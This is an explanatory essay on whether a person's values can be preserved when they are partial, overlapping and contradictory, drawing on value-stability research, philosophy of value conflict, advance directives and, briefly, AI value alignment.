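# Can Human Values Be Preserved If They Are Partial, Overlapping and Contradictory?

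## What it would mean to preserve someone's values

Preserving a person's values means making sure that what they care about continues to matter later in their life, in decisions others make for them, or after their death. Parents, doctors, lawmakers and people who build AI systems talk about doing this, often as if each person, or humanity as a whole, had a definite set of values to preserve. Psychologists who study how values form and philosophers who study how they change have given reasons to doubt that such a set exists.

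### One person at three ages

Take an invented person, Karin, who cares all her life about honesty, loyalty to her family and success.

At seven, Karin takes honesty to mean not saying false things to grown-ups. She has never considered whether keeping quiet can deceive someone. Loyalty means not telling tales on her brother, and success means swimming faster than the girl in the next lane. Then her brother breaks a neighbour's window, her mother asks who did it, and Karin cannot give an answer that is both honest and loyal.

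At 25, she sells commercial property and puts success first in the office. She never tells a buyer anything false, but she will let a misunderstanding stand when it is useful, and she would be ashamed of that at her parents' table. She misses her father's birthday for a client, and some days she thinks she was right and other days she thinks she was wrong.

At 60, Karin considers it dishonest to mislead someone by staying silent, and she thinks less of some sales she was once proud of. Success matters less to her than it once did. Every evening her mother, who has dementia, asks when her husband will be home, and Karin answers "later", although he died nine years ago.

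Karin's values are partial, because at every age they give her no guidance on some questions. They also overlap. To her, loyalty to her brother includes being honest with him, and a reputation for honesty helps her sell. Psychologists' categories show the same overlap. In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) measured benevolence, which they define as caring for the welfare of people close to oneself, with the items honest, helpful and forgiving. On that scale, Karin's honesty and much of her family loyalty count towards a single value, so the conflict over the broken window is within that value.

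A person who values both honesty and loyalty is not contradicting herself, as she would be if she believed a door was both open and shut. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist whose theory guides most current research on values, holds that people can and do pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings, but not in a single act. The difficulty arises when one act has to serve both values. Even then, a sceptic about preservation must also claim that the person has no settled view of which value should give way, as is true of Karin at 25.

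*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) followed Germans from their twenties into their forties and found that power and success became less important to them with age, while care for others, security and tradition became more important.

### Values and their neighbours

A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or honouring across many situations. A person's value set is all of their values and the order of importance among them. A value bundle is a group of values that guides a person in one role or kind of situation, and it may conflict with the same person's other bundles. Karin at 25 has one bundle for the office and another for her parents' house. Daniel and colleagues describe earlier work in which Daniel and Knafo found a similar pattern among real people. As students, people gave high importance to achievement and low importance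 to benevolence, while as family members they stressed benevolence, conformity and tradition and cared less about independence.

Schwartz distinguishes values from attitudes and norms because values apply across situations, while attitudes and norms usually concern a specific action, object or situation. A value can apply across situations without being active all the time. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* distinguishes value traits, a person's general goals, from value states, those goals as a particular situation activates them. Karin still values success during a funeral, even if that value is inactive there, so a sceptic cannot count every such lull as an inconsistency. Bundles are the harder case because the importance of a value, and not only its activation, differs from role to role.

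A preference ranks options. Karin's preference for a small flat near her mother over a large one across town reflects several of her values, while her preference for tea over coffee reflects none of them. Preferences can change while values stay the same. *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) gives the example of a person who likes chocolate and wants a yellow box because they think it contains some. When they learn that the box is empty, they stop wanting it because only their belief about the box has changed.

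A moral judgment is a verdict on a particular act or case, such as Karin's verdict at seven that it would be wrong to name her brother. Many psychologists suppose that values underlie such verdicts. If so, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) argue in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, somebody who condemns a lie because they value honesty should also condemn lies on other topics, whether told to friends, strangers or colleagues, and should at least give the same verdict on exactly the same case twice. If people reverse a verdict within days for no reason, this is evidence against a stable value behind it. A reversal after new arguments or second thoughts is different, and many philosophers would welcome it.

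*Pro-environmental habits* follows the psychologist Bas Verplanken in defining habits as automatic responses to particular cues, which people acquire by repeating a behaviour in a stable setting. A habit may start as a deliberate way to reach a goal and continue after the person has given up that goal. According to *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition*, a habit can run even when it does not fit the person's goal and no longer brings any reward. At 60, Karin says "I'm fine" whenever anyone asks how she is, whether or not it is true. An observer who inferred her values from her behaviour would conclude that she cares little about honesty.

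### Three ways to be stable

Psychologists who report that values are stable may mean different things. Rank-order stability is how much people keep their position relative to others on a value over time. Mean-level change is a rise or fall in a group's average rating of a value. Suppose Karin and three former classmates rate the importance of success from 1 to 6 at age 25 and again at 60.

| | Success at 25 | Success at 60 |
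|---|---|---|
| Karin | 6 | 4 |
| Paul | 5 | 3 |
| Lotte | 4 | 2 |
| Sven | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The average has dropped by two points, which is a large mean-level change. But everyone has kept the same rank. Karin still cares most about success and Paul comes next, so rank-order stability is perfect.

Researchers usually express rank-order stability as a test-retest correlation, which is the correlation between the same people's answers to the same questions on two occasions. It is 1 in the example, and would be near 0 if the early answers did not help predict the late ones. Psychometricians often call anything above 0.70 adequate, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this threshold is only a convention, and they find it difficult to say what a lower figure would imply about the values behind people's answers.

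The same calculation works across roles instead of years. Daniel and colleagues had about 2,000 adolescents in Israel and Germany rate the same twelve items separately as a family member, as a student and as an Israeli or German. Ratings of the same value in different roles correlated at 0.42 on average in Israel and 0.52 in Germany. A teenager who cares more than others about politeness at home therefore tends to care more than others about it at school too, though perhaps less than they do at home.

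None of these figures describes how one person ranks their own values. Suppose Karin at 25 rates success 6, loyalty 5 and honesty 4, and at 60 rates honesty 6, loyalty 5 and success 4. Her priorities have reversed, even if her rank among her classmates on success has stayed the same. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) therefore calculates a separate measure, value-profile stability, by correlating each person's ranking of values at one time with the same person's ranking at another. This measure matters most for preserving Karin's values, because a population can have a high rank-order correlation even if its members have reversed their priorities together.

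### Three kinds of change

Ammann distinguishes three ways in which values change. In replacement, a new value displaces an old one on the same matter. For example, Anna eats meat, comes to see the moral standing of animals differently, and turns vegetarian. In addition, which Ammann calls value development, a person takes on a new value without giving any up, as when Bob still prizes courage but comes to prize compassion too. In refinement, a person makes an existing value more precise or elaborate. Clara first understands honesty as not knowingly saying false things, and later extends it to deceptions that involve no false statement. Karin's understanding of honesty changed in this way between the ages of 25 and 60.

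Ammann does not insist that the list is complete, and it leaves out changes in the relative importance of values. Karin's wish for success became less important relative to her other values, without being replaced or refined. Value-profile stability reflects this kind of reordering, but a questionnaire that lists "honest" as an item could easily miss how her honesty changed.

Two tests distinguish real change from apparent change. First, the change must make a substantive difference to how the person reasons and acts, which rules out someone who merely complies at gunpoint. Second, it must have been possible for the change to go another way. Clara, for example, might instead have worked out a view on white lies, or on whether reluctant honesty is worth less than willing honesty. If her path had been inevitable, one could say that she had held the later value all along in latent form.

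The theory of latent values would help anyone who hopes to find a fixed set of values already present in a child. Ammann replies that early leanings do not fully determine adult values. A child who finds all violence atrocious may grow into a pacifist, or into an adult who thinks that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. If both outcomes were possible, the child did not yet hold the adult's value. If only one was possible and nobody could have known which, the theory does not help predict anything. This reply seems right, but it leaves open that inborn tendencies make some outcomes more likely than others.

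### The sceptical argument

The case against preserving values can now be set out in steps.

1. A person's values always form in a partial, overlapping and contradictory way (the formation premise).
2. Preservation needs a definite, consistent and lasting object (the object premise).
3. The only candidate for that object is the person's values as the person actually holds them (the as-held premise).
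4. So there is nothing to preserve.

The conclusion does not follow without the third step, which is easy to leave unstated. The premise about how values form also has to be stronger than its wording suggests. Children pick up their first language in scraps and still end up with a grammar, so the messy way values form does not prove that they stay messy. The sceptic has to claim that adults' values remain partial and contradictory, and go on changing.

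The word "always" makes this an empirical claim, which evidence about children and adults could overturn. *Research on value development in the school context* (Makarova, Döring and colleagues, 2025) reports that children as young as five have a clear and differentiated understanding of values, and that incoherence in the structure of their values emerges later, between childhood and adolescence. Incoherence here means a poor fit with the pattern of compatible and conflicting values that Schwartz's theory predicts, not logical inconsistency. Even so, these findings count against the simplest version of the claim, in which confusion comes first and order later, if at all.

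The object premise is different because no survey could settle it. People preserve dialects whose borders nobody can draw and legal codes that contain conflicting statutes. A sceptic can answer that recording a dialect doesn't require a decision, whereas acting on Karin's values does, because if she can no longer speak for herself, whoever acts for her must put either honesty or loyalty first.

There are at least five things that one might try to preserve all the same.

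The first is the person's order of priorities. People who favour this reject the formation premise, at least for adults. They accept that children learn values piecemeal, but argue that the result is an ordered and fairly lasting structure. Psychologists chart this structure on a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite.

Others would preserve an idealised version of Karin's values, the ones she would hold if she were fully informed and had reflected carefully. They can accept everything the sceptic says about her current values, including that they consist of partial preferences, which rank some options and leave the rest unranked. But they reject the as-held premise.

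Another candidate for what to preserve is the way a person revises their values. Its defenders reject the object premise's demand that a value last unchanged. A constitution survives amendments made under its own rules, and on this view Karin's honesty likewise survived when she refined it herself, though it would not have survived manipulation.

One can also try to preserve the things people value. Karin cares about her brother more than about her own caring, and he is a definite object of care whatever state her values are in. People who take this approach again reject the as-held premise. So do those who propose to preserve later people's freedom to choose, which doesn't require anyone to have a settled set of values. Supporters of this second proposal can accept that present values can't be preserved without regarding that as a loss.

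### Where the question matters

Everyone who raises a child has to take some position on whether to pass on their own values. Ethical Systems' *Against the “Value Alignment” of Future Artificial Intelligence* imagines that parents could press a button in a child's infancy to ensure that the adult will share their religion, politics and way of life, and concludes that pressing it would grossly violate the child's autonomy. Duties to later generations raise the same issue on a larger scale, because people today can build institutions that keep their own values in force for a very long time and that their descendants would struggle to undo. This is known as lock-in.

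Developers who want AI systems to follow human values need some account of what those values are. Many train their systems on large collections of people's preferences. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) questions whether a system that fits people's preferences also fits their values. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* aims to extract one consistent set of goals from a single person's inconsistent values. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), by contrast, denies that anyone can fix the relevant values in advance and proposes that users work them out, and contest them, as they go.

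The question is most pressing for advance directives, the written instructions people leave about their medical care in case they become unable to decide. *Eudaimonia and well-being* (Byers, 2020) reviews a long dispute over Margo, a woman with dementia who plainly enjoyed her life and expressed no wish to die. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that if someone like Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment, doctors should follow it, because her interest in the shape of her whole life outweighs her present contentment. Rebecca Dresser objected that people cannot know beforehand how dementia will change their values. Agnieszka Jaworska argued that people with dementia can keep much of their capacity to value things, so their present wishes may express more than passing pleasure. Jennifer Hawkins held that something can be in a person's best interests only if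 it improves her present experience or she now regards it as good. By that test, following such a directive would not be good for Margo.

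## The view that adults have a stable core of values

An advance directive is easiest to defend if the person who signed it had priorities that would have lasted. Many psychologists believe that most adults have such priorities. On this view, Karin's values settle into an order of importance as she grows up and then change order only slowly. A doctor or a daughter could find out that order and act on it.

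### Ten values in a circle

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives ten values from what people everywhere must do: meet their biological needs, coordinate with others and keep their groups alive. For example, people value conformity because groups survive only if their members restrain impulses that might hurt others. The table lists the ten values in their order around a circle, so universalism, at the bottom, is next to self-direction, at the top.

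| Value | What it aims at |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | one's own pleasure |
| Achievement | success by society's standards |
| Power | status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | safety and stability for oneself and society |
| Conformity | not upsetting others or breaking social rules |
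| Tradition | respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature |

Two values are neighbours on the circle if the same act can usually serve both. When Karin closes a large sale, she serves achievement by showing competence and power by gaining standing in the firm. Two values are opposites if acts that serve one tend to get in the way of the other. Karin misses her father's birthday because of the same client, so her pursuit of achievement gets in the way of benevolence. Stimulation is opposite tradition because pursuing novelty tends to undermine old customs.

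Schwartz sorts the values into four groups. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

The theory therefore predicts that everybody will experience conflict between their values. Schwartz adds that people rarely think about their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them when an act would serve one cherished value and harm another. So Karin's wish for both the sale and the birthday is not a sign of disorder.

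In this theory, a set of values is disordered if it does not follow the order of the circle. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, explain how to test a single person's ranking. The theory predicts that someone who ranks stimulation first will rank hedonism and self-direction next, in either order, followed by achievement and universalism, then power and benevolence, and finally tradition, conformity and security. The closer a person's actual ranking is to the predicted one, the greater their structural coherence.

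Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017), in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, conclude that the value circle represents most individuals well. But Smallenbroek and colleagues cite a finding by Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke that more than 30 per cent of people across European countries have an erratic order of values that does not match the theory, which is a lot of exceptions for a view about adults in general.

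The defenders need evidence that Karin will keep her own priorities, and even a perfect fit to the circle would not provide it. The circle describes which values go together, and two people with opposite priorities can fit it equally well. Evidence for the circle also has no bearing on conflicts within a single value, such as the one over the broken window.

Psychologists mostly use questionnaires to find out people's priorities. In one of Schwartz's, people rate 57 terms from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In another, they read descriptions of imaginary people, such as a woman who wants to be very successful and hopes others will notice, and rate how much they resemble each one. Respondents tend to rate almost everything as important, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings to get the importance of each value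 relative to the others. A value's score can therefore fall because other values have risen, even if the person cares about it as much as ever. Best-worst questionnaires avoid uniformly high ratings by having people choose the most and least important of a few values at a time.

### Following the same adults for years

Older people tend to care more about security and tradition than younger people do. They may have come to care more as they aged, or they may belong to a generation that always did. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart with one-off surveys, and few have followed the same adults long enough to try.

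Smallenbroek and colleagues used two German panels. The first began with a 1985 survey of young people in and around the peace movement. Between 1999 and 2017, 242 of them rated ten values every three and a half years, starting at an average age of 28. On a nine-point scale, conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 and self-transcendence from 6.19 to 6.41. Self-enhancement fell by 0.2. Openness to change dipped in their thirties and then returned to exactly where it started. These changes are small for 18 years, but the participants answered a peace researcher's questionnaires for three decades without pay, so they are not typical adults.

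The second panel consists of 7,833 people of similar birth years, drawn from a representative survey of German households. It runs from 1990 to 2016, during which their average age rose from 21 to 45. Their values changed more than those in the first panel. On a four-point scale, where people typically differed from the average by about 0.6, openness to change fell by about 0.43 and conservation rose by nearly as much. Self-enhancement fell by between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on education, and self-transcendence rose by 0.15. Most of the change happened between people's mid-twenties and mid-thirties.

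Two details weaken the second result. Only 22 per cent of the participants gave answers spanning the whole period. The survey was also not designed for Schwartz's theory, so the team had to measure conservation by how much people wanted a happy partnership and children. Someone who wants children more at 35 than at 21 has not necessarily become more attached to order and tradition.

The team concludes that adults' values are not stable and keep developing, though more slowly than in youth. Between roughly 40 and 55 per cent of the variation in scores was within individuals, but people's individual trends over time accounted for only about 3 to 10 per cent of the variation. Most of the remaining variation within individuals consists of ups and downs around a person's usual level, some of which must come from careless or uncertain answers. A defender of the stable core can accept these figures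 and still say that Karin's usual level should be preserved.

In the Netherlands, two teams analysed the same panel and disagreed about why age groups differ. Leijen and colleagues used only the 1,599 people who had answered in all seven waves between 2008 and 2020, and sorted them into four generations. The youngest, who were 21 on average at the start, cared far more about hedonism than the oldest did. No generation's average for hedonism changed over the 12 years, though it should have fallen if people lose interest in pleasure as they age. The youngest did change in other ways, such as rating stimulation roughly half a point less important on a seven-point scale. In the older generations most changes were slight, and the team attributes most differences in adult values to generation.

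Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, attribute most of the same differences to age. Their sample of 10,860 participants aged 25 to 70 included people who had dropped out, and they used ten birth cohorts instead of four. They left out 2020 because of the pandemic and allowed for unemployment and economic growth. On average, universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or about a quarter of a standard deviation over 11 years. Stimulation and achievement fell, but at a slower rate, and benevolence, conformity and self-direction showed no average change. Some people changed twice as fast as the average, while others did not change.

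More data of this kind would not fully resolve the disagreement. A person's age is the calendar year minus the year of birth, so nobody can separate the effects of age, generation and historical period without assuming something about at least one of them. Neither team followed anyone for 35 years, so their data don't directly show how someone like Karin will change between 25 and 60. If generation explains most of the differences, her priorities at 25 are a fair guide to her priorities at 60, but if age does, she will probably come to resemble today's 60-year-olds.

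They do agree that young adults change most. The case for a stable core is therefore better for Karin at 60 than at 25.

Schwartz expects adults' values to change in response to wars and economic depressions, physical ageing, and stages of life such as parenthood and widowhood. People generally come to care more about values they can easily pursue and less about values they are blocked from pursuing, so a job with a lot of freedom makes self-direction more important to them. The exceptions are power and security, which matter more to people who lack them. If this is right, middle-aged people's values may be stable partly because their jobs and marriages are. A move to a nursing home could then change priorities that had been stable for decades.

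### Are the most important values more stable?

A stable core need not include all of a person's values. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) offers the best evidence that the values people hold most strongly are also the ones that last.

The researchers surveyed 2,875 Australian adults in 2017 and again in 2019. The average age at the start was 54. Participants saw 21 sets of five values and chose the most and least important in each set. Every value appeared with every other exactly once. The 20 values came from a finer version of Schwartz's list, which divides power, for example, into dominance over people and control over resources. A group of 2,424 also completed a questionnaire on personality traits, which are a person's typical ways of behaving, thinking and feeling, whether or not the person cares about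 them.

The test-retest correlation over two years averaged 0.55 for values and 0.75 for traits, which at first seems to support the sceptic. But an ordinary correlation gives one figure for everyone, whether they care about a value intensely or hardly at all. So Lake and colleagues also calculated quantile correlations, which estimate how closely the two sets of scores go together around a chosen point in the range from low to high. Each estimate uses all participants but weights them differently, instead of splitting them into groups. At the 80th percentile of importance, the average correlation for values rose to 0.77. For traits it was 0.74 at the same percentile, close to their overall figure.

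| Value | 20th percentile | Overall | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over resources | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Achievement | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Tradition | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Benevolence (caring) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Benevolence (dependability) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Security (societal) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Security (personal) | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Lake and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 values were more stable in people who cared more about them. For example, scores for control over resources in 2017 predicted scores in 2019 very well among people to whom it mattered a great deal, but poorly among those who cared little about it. They think that people act more often on values they care about, and that each such act strengthens the value. In earlier research, Lake and other colleagues found that tradition correlated at 0.63 with an index of behaviour a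 year later among people who valued it most, and at 0.22 among those who valued it least.

The main exceptions were benevolence and security. Both kinds of benevolence were slightly less stable at the extremes than in the middle, and security followed no consistent pattern. Lake and colleagues suggest that almost everyone is under social pressure to be caring and careful, so acting that way may strengthen their sense of the norm more than a personal value.

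These exceptions are a problem for the defenders' view because benevolence and security were the most important values in the sample overall. The result is stronger evidence for the stability of Karin's ambition at 25 than for the stability of her honesty or loyalty.

The defenders could reply that a low correlation is compatible with a very stable value. If nearly everyone puts benevolence near the top, people's scores will be close together, and small changes will alter their positions relative to one another even though benevolence stays near the top for all of them. But the same reasoning could weaken the defenders' best result. Most people may put control over resources near the bottom, so their scores would crowd together at the low end, and some of the gap between 0.25 and 0.92 could come from the spread of scores rather than from how firmly people hold the value.

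### What a correlation says about one person

A correlation of 0.55 describes a group, so it does not show who moved or why. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69 out of every 100 people who start in the upper half on a value will still be there two years later, compared with 50 if the first score predicted nothing. People's answers are therefore not random, but it is unsafe to assume that any particular person has stayed where they were.

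Some people's answers changed even though their values didn't. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite an average correlation of 0.75 when people answered again after only six weeks, and few people can have revised their priorities in that time. The correlation of 0.55 over two years looks considerably more stable when compared with 0.75 than with a perfect correlation of 1.

The strongest evidence of stability comes from comparing short and long intervals. In Leijen and colleagues' panel, correlations between neighbouring waves, one to three years apart, averaged 0.53, and the correlation between the first and last waves, 12 years apart, was 0.44. If people's positions had drifted, with each wave depending only on the one before, the 12-year correlation would have been about 0.02 (0.53 to the sixth power, for the six intervals). People's answers therefore vary a good deal from one wave to the next,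 but around a position that hardly changes.

Leijen and colleagues' figures for value-profile stability are more relevant to Karin. They compare each person's own ranking of nine values in 2008 and 2020. The median correlation was 0.70. A quarter of people had correlations below 0.47, and a quarter had correlations above 0.84. The lowest was −0.97, an almost complete reversal. The average was 0.48 in the youngest generation and 0.64 among the Baby-boomers, who were in their mid-fifties on average in 2008.

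Even when the correlation between a person's old and new rankings of their values is 0.70, their core values may or may not have changed. Suppose that Karin's first value changes places with her fifth, her second with her third, and her sixth with her seventh. The correlation is 0.70, and someone who relied on her old ranking would put the wrong value first. The correlation is also 0.70 if her top four values stay where they are, while her fifth changes places with her eighth and her sixth with her ninth. Her core is then intact, and anyone acting for her could rely on it. Lake and colleagues' results make the second pattern more likely for values such as achievement, but the correlation alone is not enough to tell which happened to Karin.

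### How far to trust the questionnaires

All these results depend on what people say about themselves. Karin at 25 might choose honesty every time because she likes to think of herself as honest, yet still let buyers misunderstand her. Psychologists would then have measured a stable self-image. Sagiv, Roccas and colleagues, in *Personal values in human life*, accept that values are subjective and reflect what people think and state about themselves. Lake and colleagues argue that people have the best access to their own motives, but recommend that others repeat the work with reports from acquaintances. They found that 92 per cent of their participants chose at least one value as most important on at least four of the five occasions it appeared. This is evidence against careless answering, but people can also report a flattering self-image consistently.

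Dropout is a more serious worry. Only 39 per cent of the people who completed Lake and colleagues' first values survey were still taking part two years later, and Leijen and colleagues' final sample was 24 per cent of the original. The Australians who stayed were older, and cared more about security and benevolence and less about stimulation and achievement. People whose lives are in upheaval may be more likely both to drop out and to change their values, in which case the panels overstate how stable adults' values are.

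The defenders can point to the second Dutch analysis, which included the dropouts and found similar rates of change for most values. Lake and colleagues add that the differences between people who stayed and those who left do not seem to match the pattern of stability they found. Both points are fair about average trends, but they cannot show how much the people who left went on to change, and someone who answers only once provides no information about change.

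A score can also stay the same while the meaning of the word changes, as the meaning of honesty did for Karin. Smallenbroek and colleagues similarly suggest that social order and respect for tradition may have had a particular meaning for their peace activists because they grew up in a divided country under the threat of nuclear war.

Researchers can test for such shifts. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that the items in their larger value scales related to those scales in the same way from one survey wave to the next. If the Dutch had generally begun to understand "helpful" or "obedient" differently, these relations would probably have changed. But the test concerns the population as a whole, so it could easily miss one woman who has come to understand honesty better. A defender of the stable-core view might answer that she still has the same value and merely understands more of what it requires,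 but this is a philosophical claim that no questionnaire can confirm.

### Do values exist apart from situations?

Some critics object to the whole idea of a core. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) bases its objection on a review of 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values, 79 per cent of which neither defined nor described what values are. It contrasts Schwartz's theory with work in anthropology. The anthropologist David Graeber suggested that what people call value may be the way they represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in a form their society recognises. On this account, Karin's loyalty consists in things like calling her mother on Sundays, in a family where that counts as loyalty, rather than in something stored in her that she takes from place to place.

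Smart and colleagues compare values to emotions, drawing on a theory in which anger is a category of very different episodes, each shaped by its circumstances, rather than one basic state. They think that what a value means, how people act on it and how it ranks against others all depend on the situation. They also consider Schwartz's theory ultimately monistic, meaning that it recognises only one kind of value, because it resolves every conflict through a single order of importance.

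The charge of monism seems mistaken. Someone can rank security above pleasure without treating them as amounts of the same thing, and Schwartz insists that the ten values have different goals. He claims that people everywhere recognise the same ten values and experience the same conflicts between them, not that they have the same priorities. He reports evidence for this shared structure from 67 nations. In 18 countries, local researchers added items that they thought his list had missed. The new items correlated with the existing values as he expected, and no eleventh value emerged.

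This is good evidence that the list is not simply a Western invention. It is weaker evidence against the anthropologists, because every added item was another abstract phrase for people to rate outside any situation, and such ratings are poorly suited to finding out how much values depend on the situation. The German, Dutch and Australian researchers all asked people how important a value was to them in general, and none asked for separate rankings for work and home.

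## The view that one person holds several conflicting sets of values

People who take this view think that Karin, at 25, ranks her values one way at the office and another way at her parents' table, and they see no reason to treat an average of the two as her real ranking. If they are right, a questionnaire that asks how important success is to her in general produces a number that doesn't match how she makes decisions in either place.

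### Theories of the divided self

In the *Republic*, Plato gives an early argument that a person has distinct parts. He starts from the principle that one thing cannot do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object. A thirsty man may want to drink and also refuse to, so Plato infers that the desire and the refusal belong to different parts of him, appetite and reason. He adds a third part, spirit, the source of anger and pride. In his story, Leontius wants to look at some corpses outside Athens, struggles with himself, and finally runs up to them, cursing his eyes. He is angry at his own appetite, so Plato concludes that anger and appetite are distinct.

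The argument may divide a person into too many parts, since by the same reasoning somebody torn between two desserts would have two appetites. Plato also thought that reason rules the other parts in a just person, so he would have told Karin's doctor to follow her reason.

The social theorist Jon Elster collected modern versions of the idea in *The Multiple Self* (1986). Some divide a person at a single time, as when people deceive themselves and seem to be both liar and victim, while others divide a life into successive selves. Elster warns against taking these divisions literally. He thinks that, outside pathological cases, there is one person with conflicting motives who has to sort them out. Karin's two bundles fit this description better than the idea that she is two people.

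The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that a person's values can conflict over time because people and other animals discount delayed rewards along a hyperbola. On his account, a reward of size A after a delay D feels worth A / (1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Suppose Karin plans to visit her parents at ten on Sunday morning. The visit is worth 100 to her, a lie-in starting at eight is worth 60, and k is 1 per hour. At ten on Saturday evening, the lie-in feels worth 60/11, or about 5.5, and the visit 100/13, or about 7.7, so she sets an alarm for eight. When it rings, the lie-in feels worth 60 and the visit only 100/3, or about 33, so she turns it off. Her ranking would never reverse if every hour of delay reduced a reward by the same percentage.

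Ainslie describes the result as bargaining between a person's present and later interests. On Saturday Karin cannot control what she will do on Sunday, but she can adopt a rule. If she treats this Sunday as a precedent, she is choosing between a long series of lie-ins and one of visits. She prefers a visit to a lie-in on all the distant Sundays, so the more Sundays she counts, the more she favours the visits.

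One formula with fixed numbers produced both choices, so none of this requires two sets of values. Anybody who copied the formula would copy the reversal too. But we can't tell from the formula whether Karin's impatience is part of what she wants or a fault in how she pursues it.

### Values as many learned pieces

In 2022 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which does not rely on a central formula. According to the theory, the brain strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to a reward in the circumstances of the time. Over a childhood this produces many separate tendencies, or shards, each of which becomes active in circumstances like those that formed it. Karin learned to race when adults praised her for winning, and she learned to stand by her brother in different situations. As she grows up, the same tendencies also respond to things she only imagines,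 such as her father's face when she cancels.

The simplest form of the account has trouble explaining sudden change. Someone who has eaten pork for 40 years may read about the minds of pigs and stop the next day, although on this account a tendency strengthened by decades of meals should outweigh a new conviction. One elaboration therefore adds a planning process, which interprets the learned pieces and looks for plans that satisfy as many of them as possible. The pieces may have several defensible interpretations. A person whose parents taught her strict rules can interpret her habits as a commitment to those rules, or as a useful guide to making people happy. If more than one interpretation is defensible, even a complete list of Karin's learned pieces would not fully determine her values.

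Israeli and German adolescents' ratings of the same value in different roles correlated at 0.42 and 0.52. When people answer the same questions again after six weeks, their answers correlate at 0.75. Ratings across roles should correlate at close to that level if people have a single set of values, and near 0 if they have a wholly separate set for each role. The adolescents' results suggest sets that overlap a good deal without being the same, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different questionnaires and age groups.

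### Berlin and Williams on conflict and loss

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin denied that a conflict between bundles is a defect that a wiser Karin would overcome. In an address that The New York Review of Books printed in 1988, he said most Western thinkers had assumed that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Reading Machiavelli made him doubt that the answers all fit together. Machiavelli admired the bold and proud citizens of ancient Rome, saw that people who lived by Christian humility could never build such a state, and offered no higher standard for choosing between the two ways of life.

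Berlin held that values can clash in the same way within one person, without either being false. Someone may be committed to both strict justice and mercy and then face a case that allows only one. He thought a world in which all good things exist together is incoherent as well as unattainable. He argued that if justice and mercy never conflicted there, the words would no longer refer to the values people have now. In an earlier passage that The Open University reproduces, he called the idea of total human fulfilment "a formal contradiction".

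Berlin also insisted that values are objective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, he may have meant that people in fact care about liberty and would be miserable without it, or that human nature makes liberty good for them. On either reading, Karin's conflict is a fact about her situation, not a mistake in her reasoning.

His practical advice is milder than his theory. He warned against dramatising the conflicts, and expected people to compromise and to set priorities that are "never final and absolute". Someone acting for Karin could follow this advice, but could not assume that her priorities in one case will hold in the next.

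Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, asked what happens to a value when a conflicting one outweighs it. Fives (2024) sets out the reasoning that Williams opposed. Suppose Karin at seven ought to tell her mother who broke the window, and also ought not to tell on her brother. Under the agglomeration principle, someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. Karin cannot do both, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so one of her duties must have been merely apparent. Once she knows which, she has no wrong to regret. By the same reasoning, Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail, did not wrong her if the fleet had the stronger claim.

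Williams instead gave up the agglomeration principle. He thought that each duty is real, although there is no duty to do both. Queloz follows him in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) and describes how the overruled value persists as regret, which can lead a person to apologise or make amends. Karin's shame about the misled buyers would be evidence that she still values honesty even when she acts against it.

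Regret does not show that values are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be ranked or traded off against each other using a common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate and still misses the chocolate. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. Her options may be exactly as bad as each other by a single standard, and her loss would be just as great. Berlin and Williams can therefore be right about loss even if all values are comparable.

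### Are some values incommensurable?

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, observes that philosophers have used "incommensurability" for a jumble of loosely related ideas. In the Stanford entry, two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that two options can be unequal even though neither is better, using the example of a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose neither career seems better for a particular person. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to the legal career, such as slightly higher pay, would make it the better one. Many people think slightly higher pay would not do this, and if they are right, the two careers were not equal.

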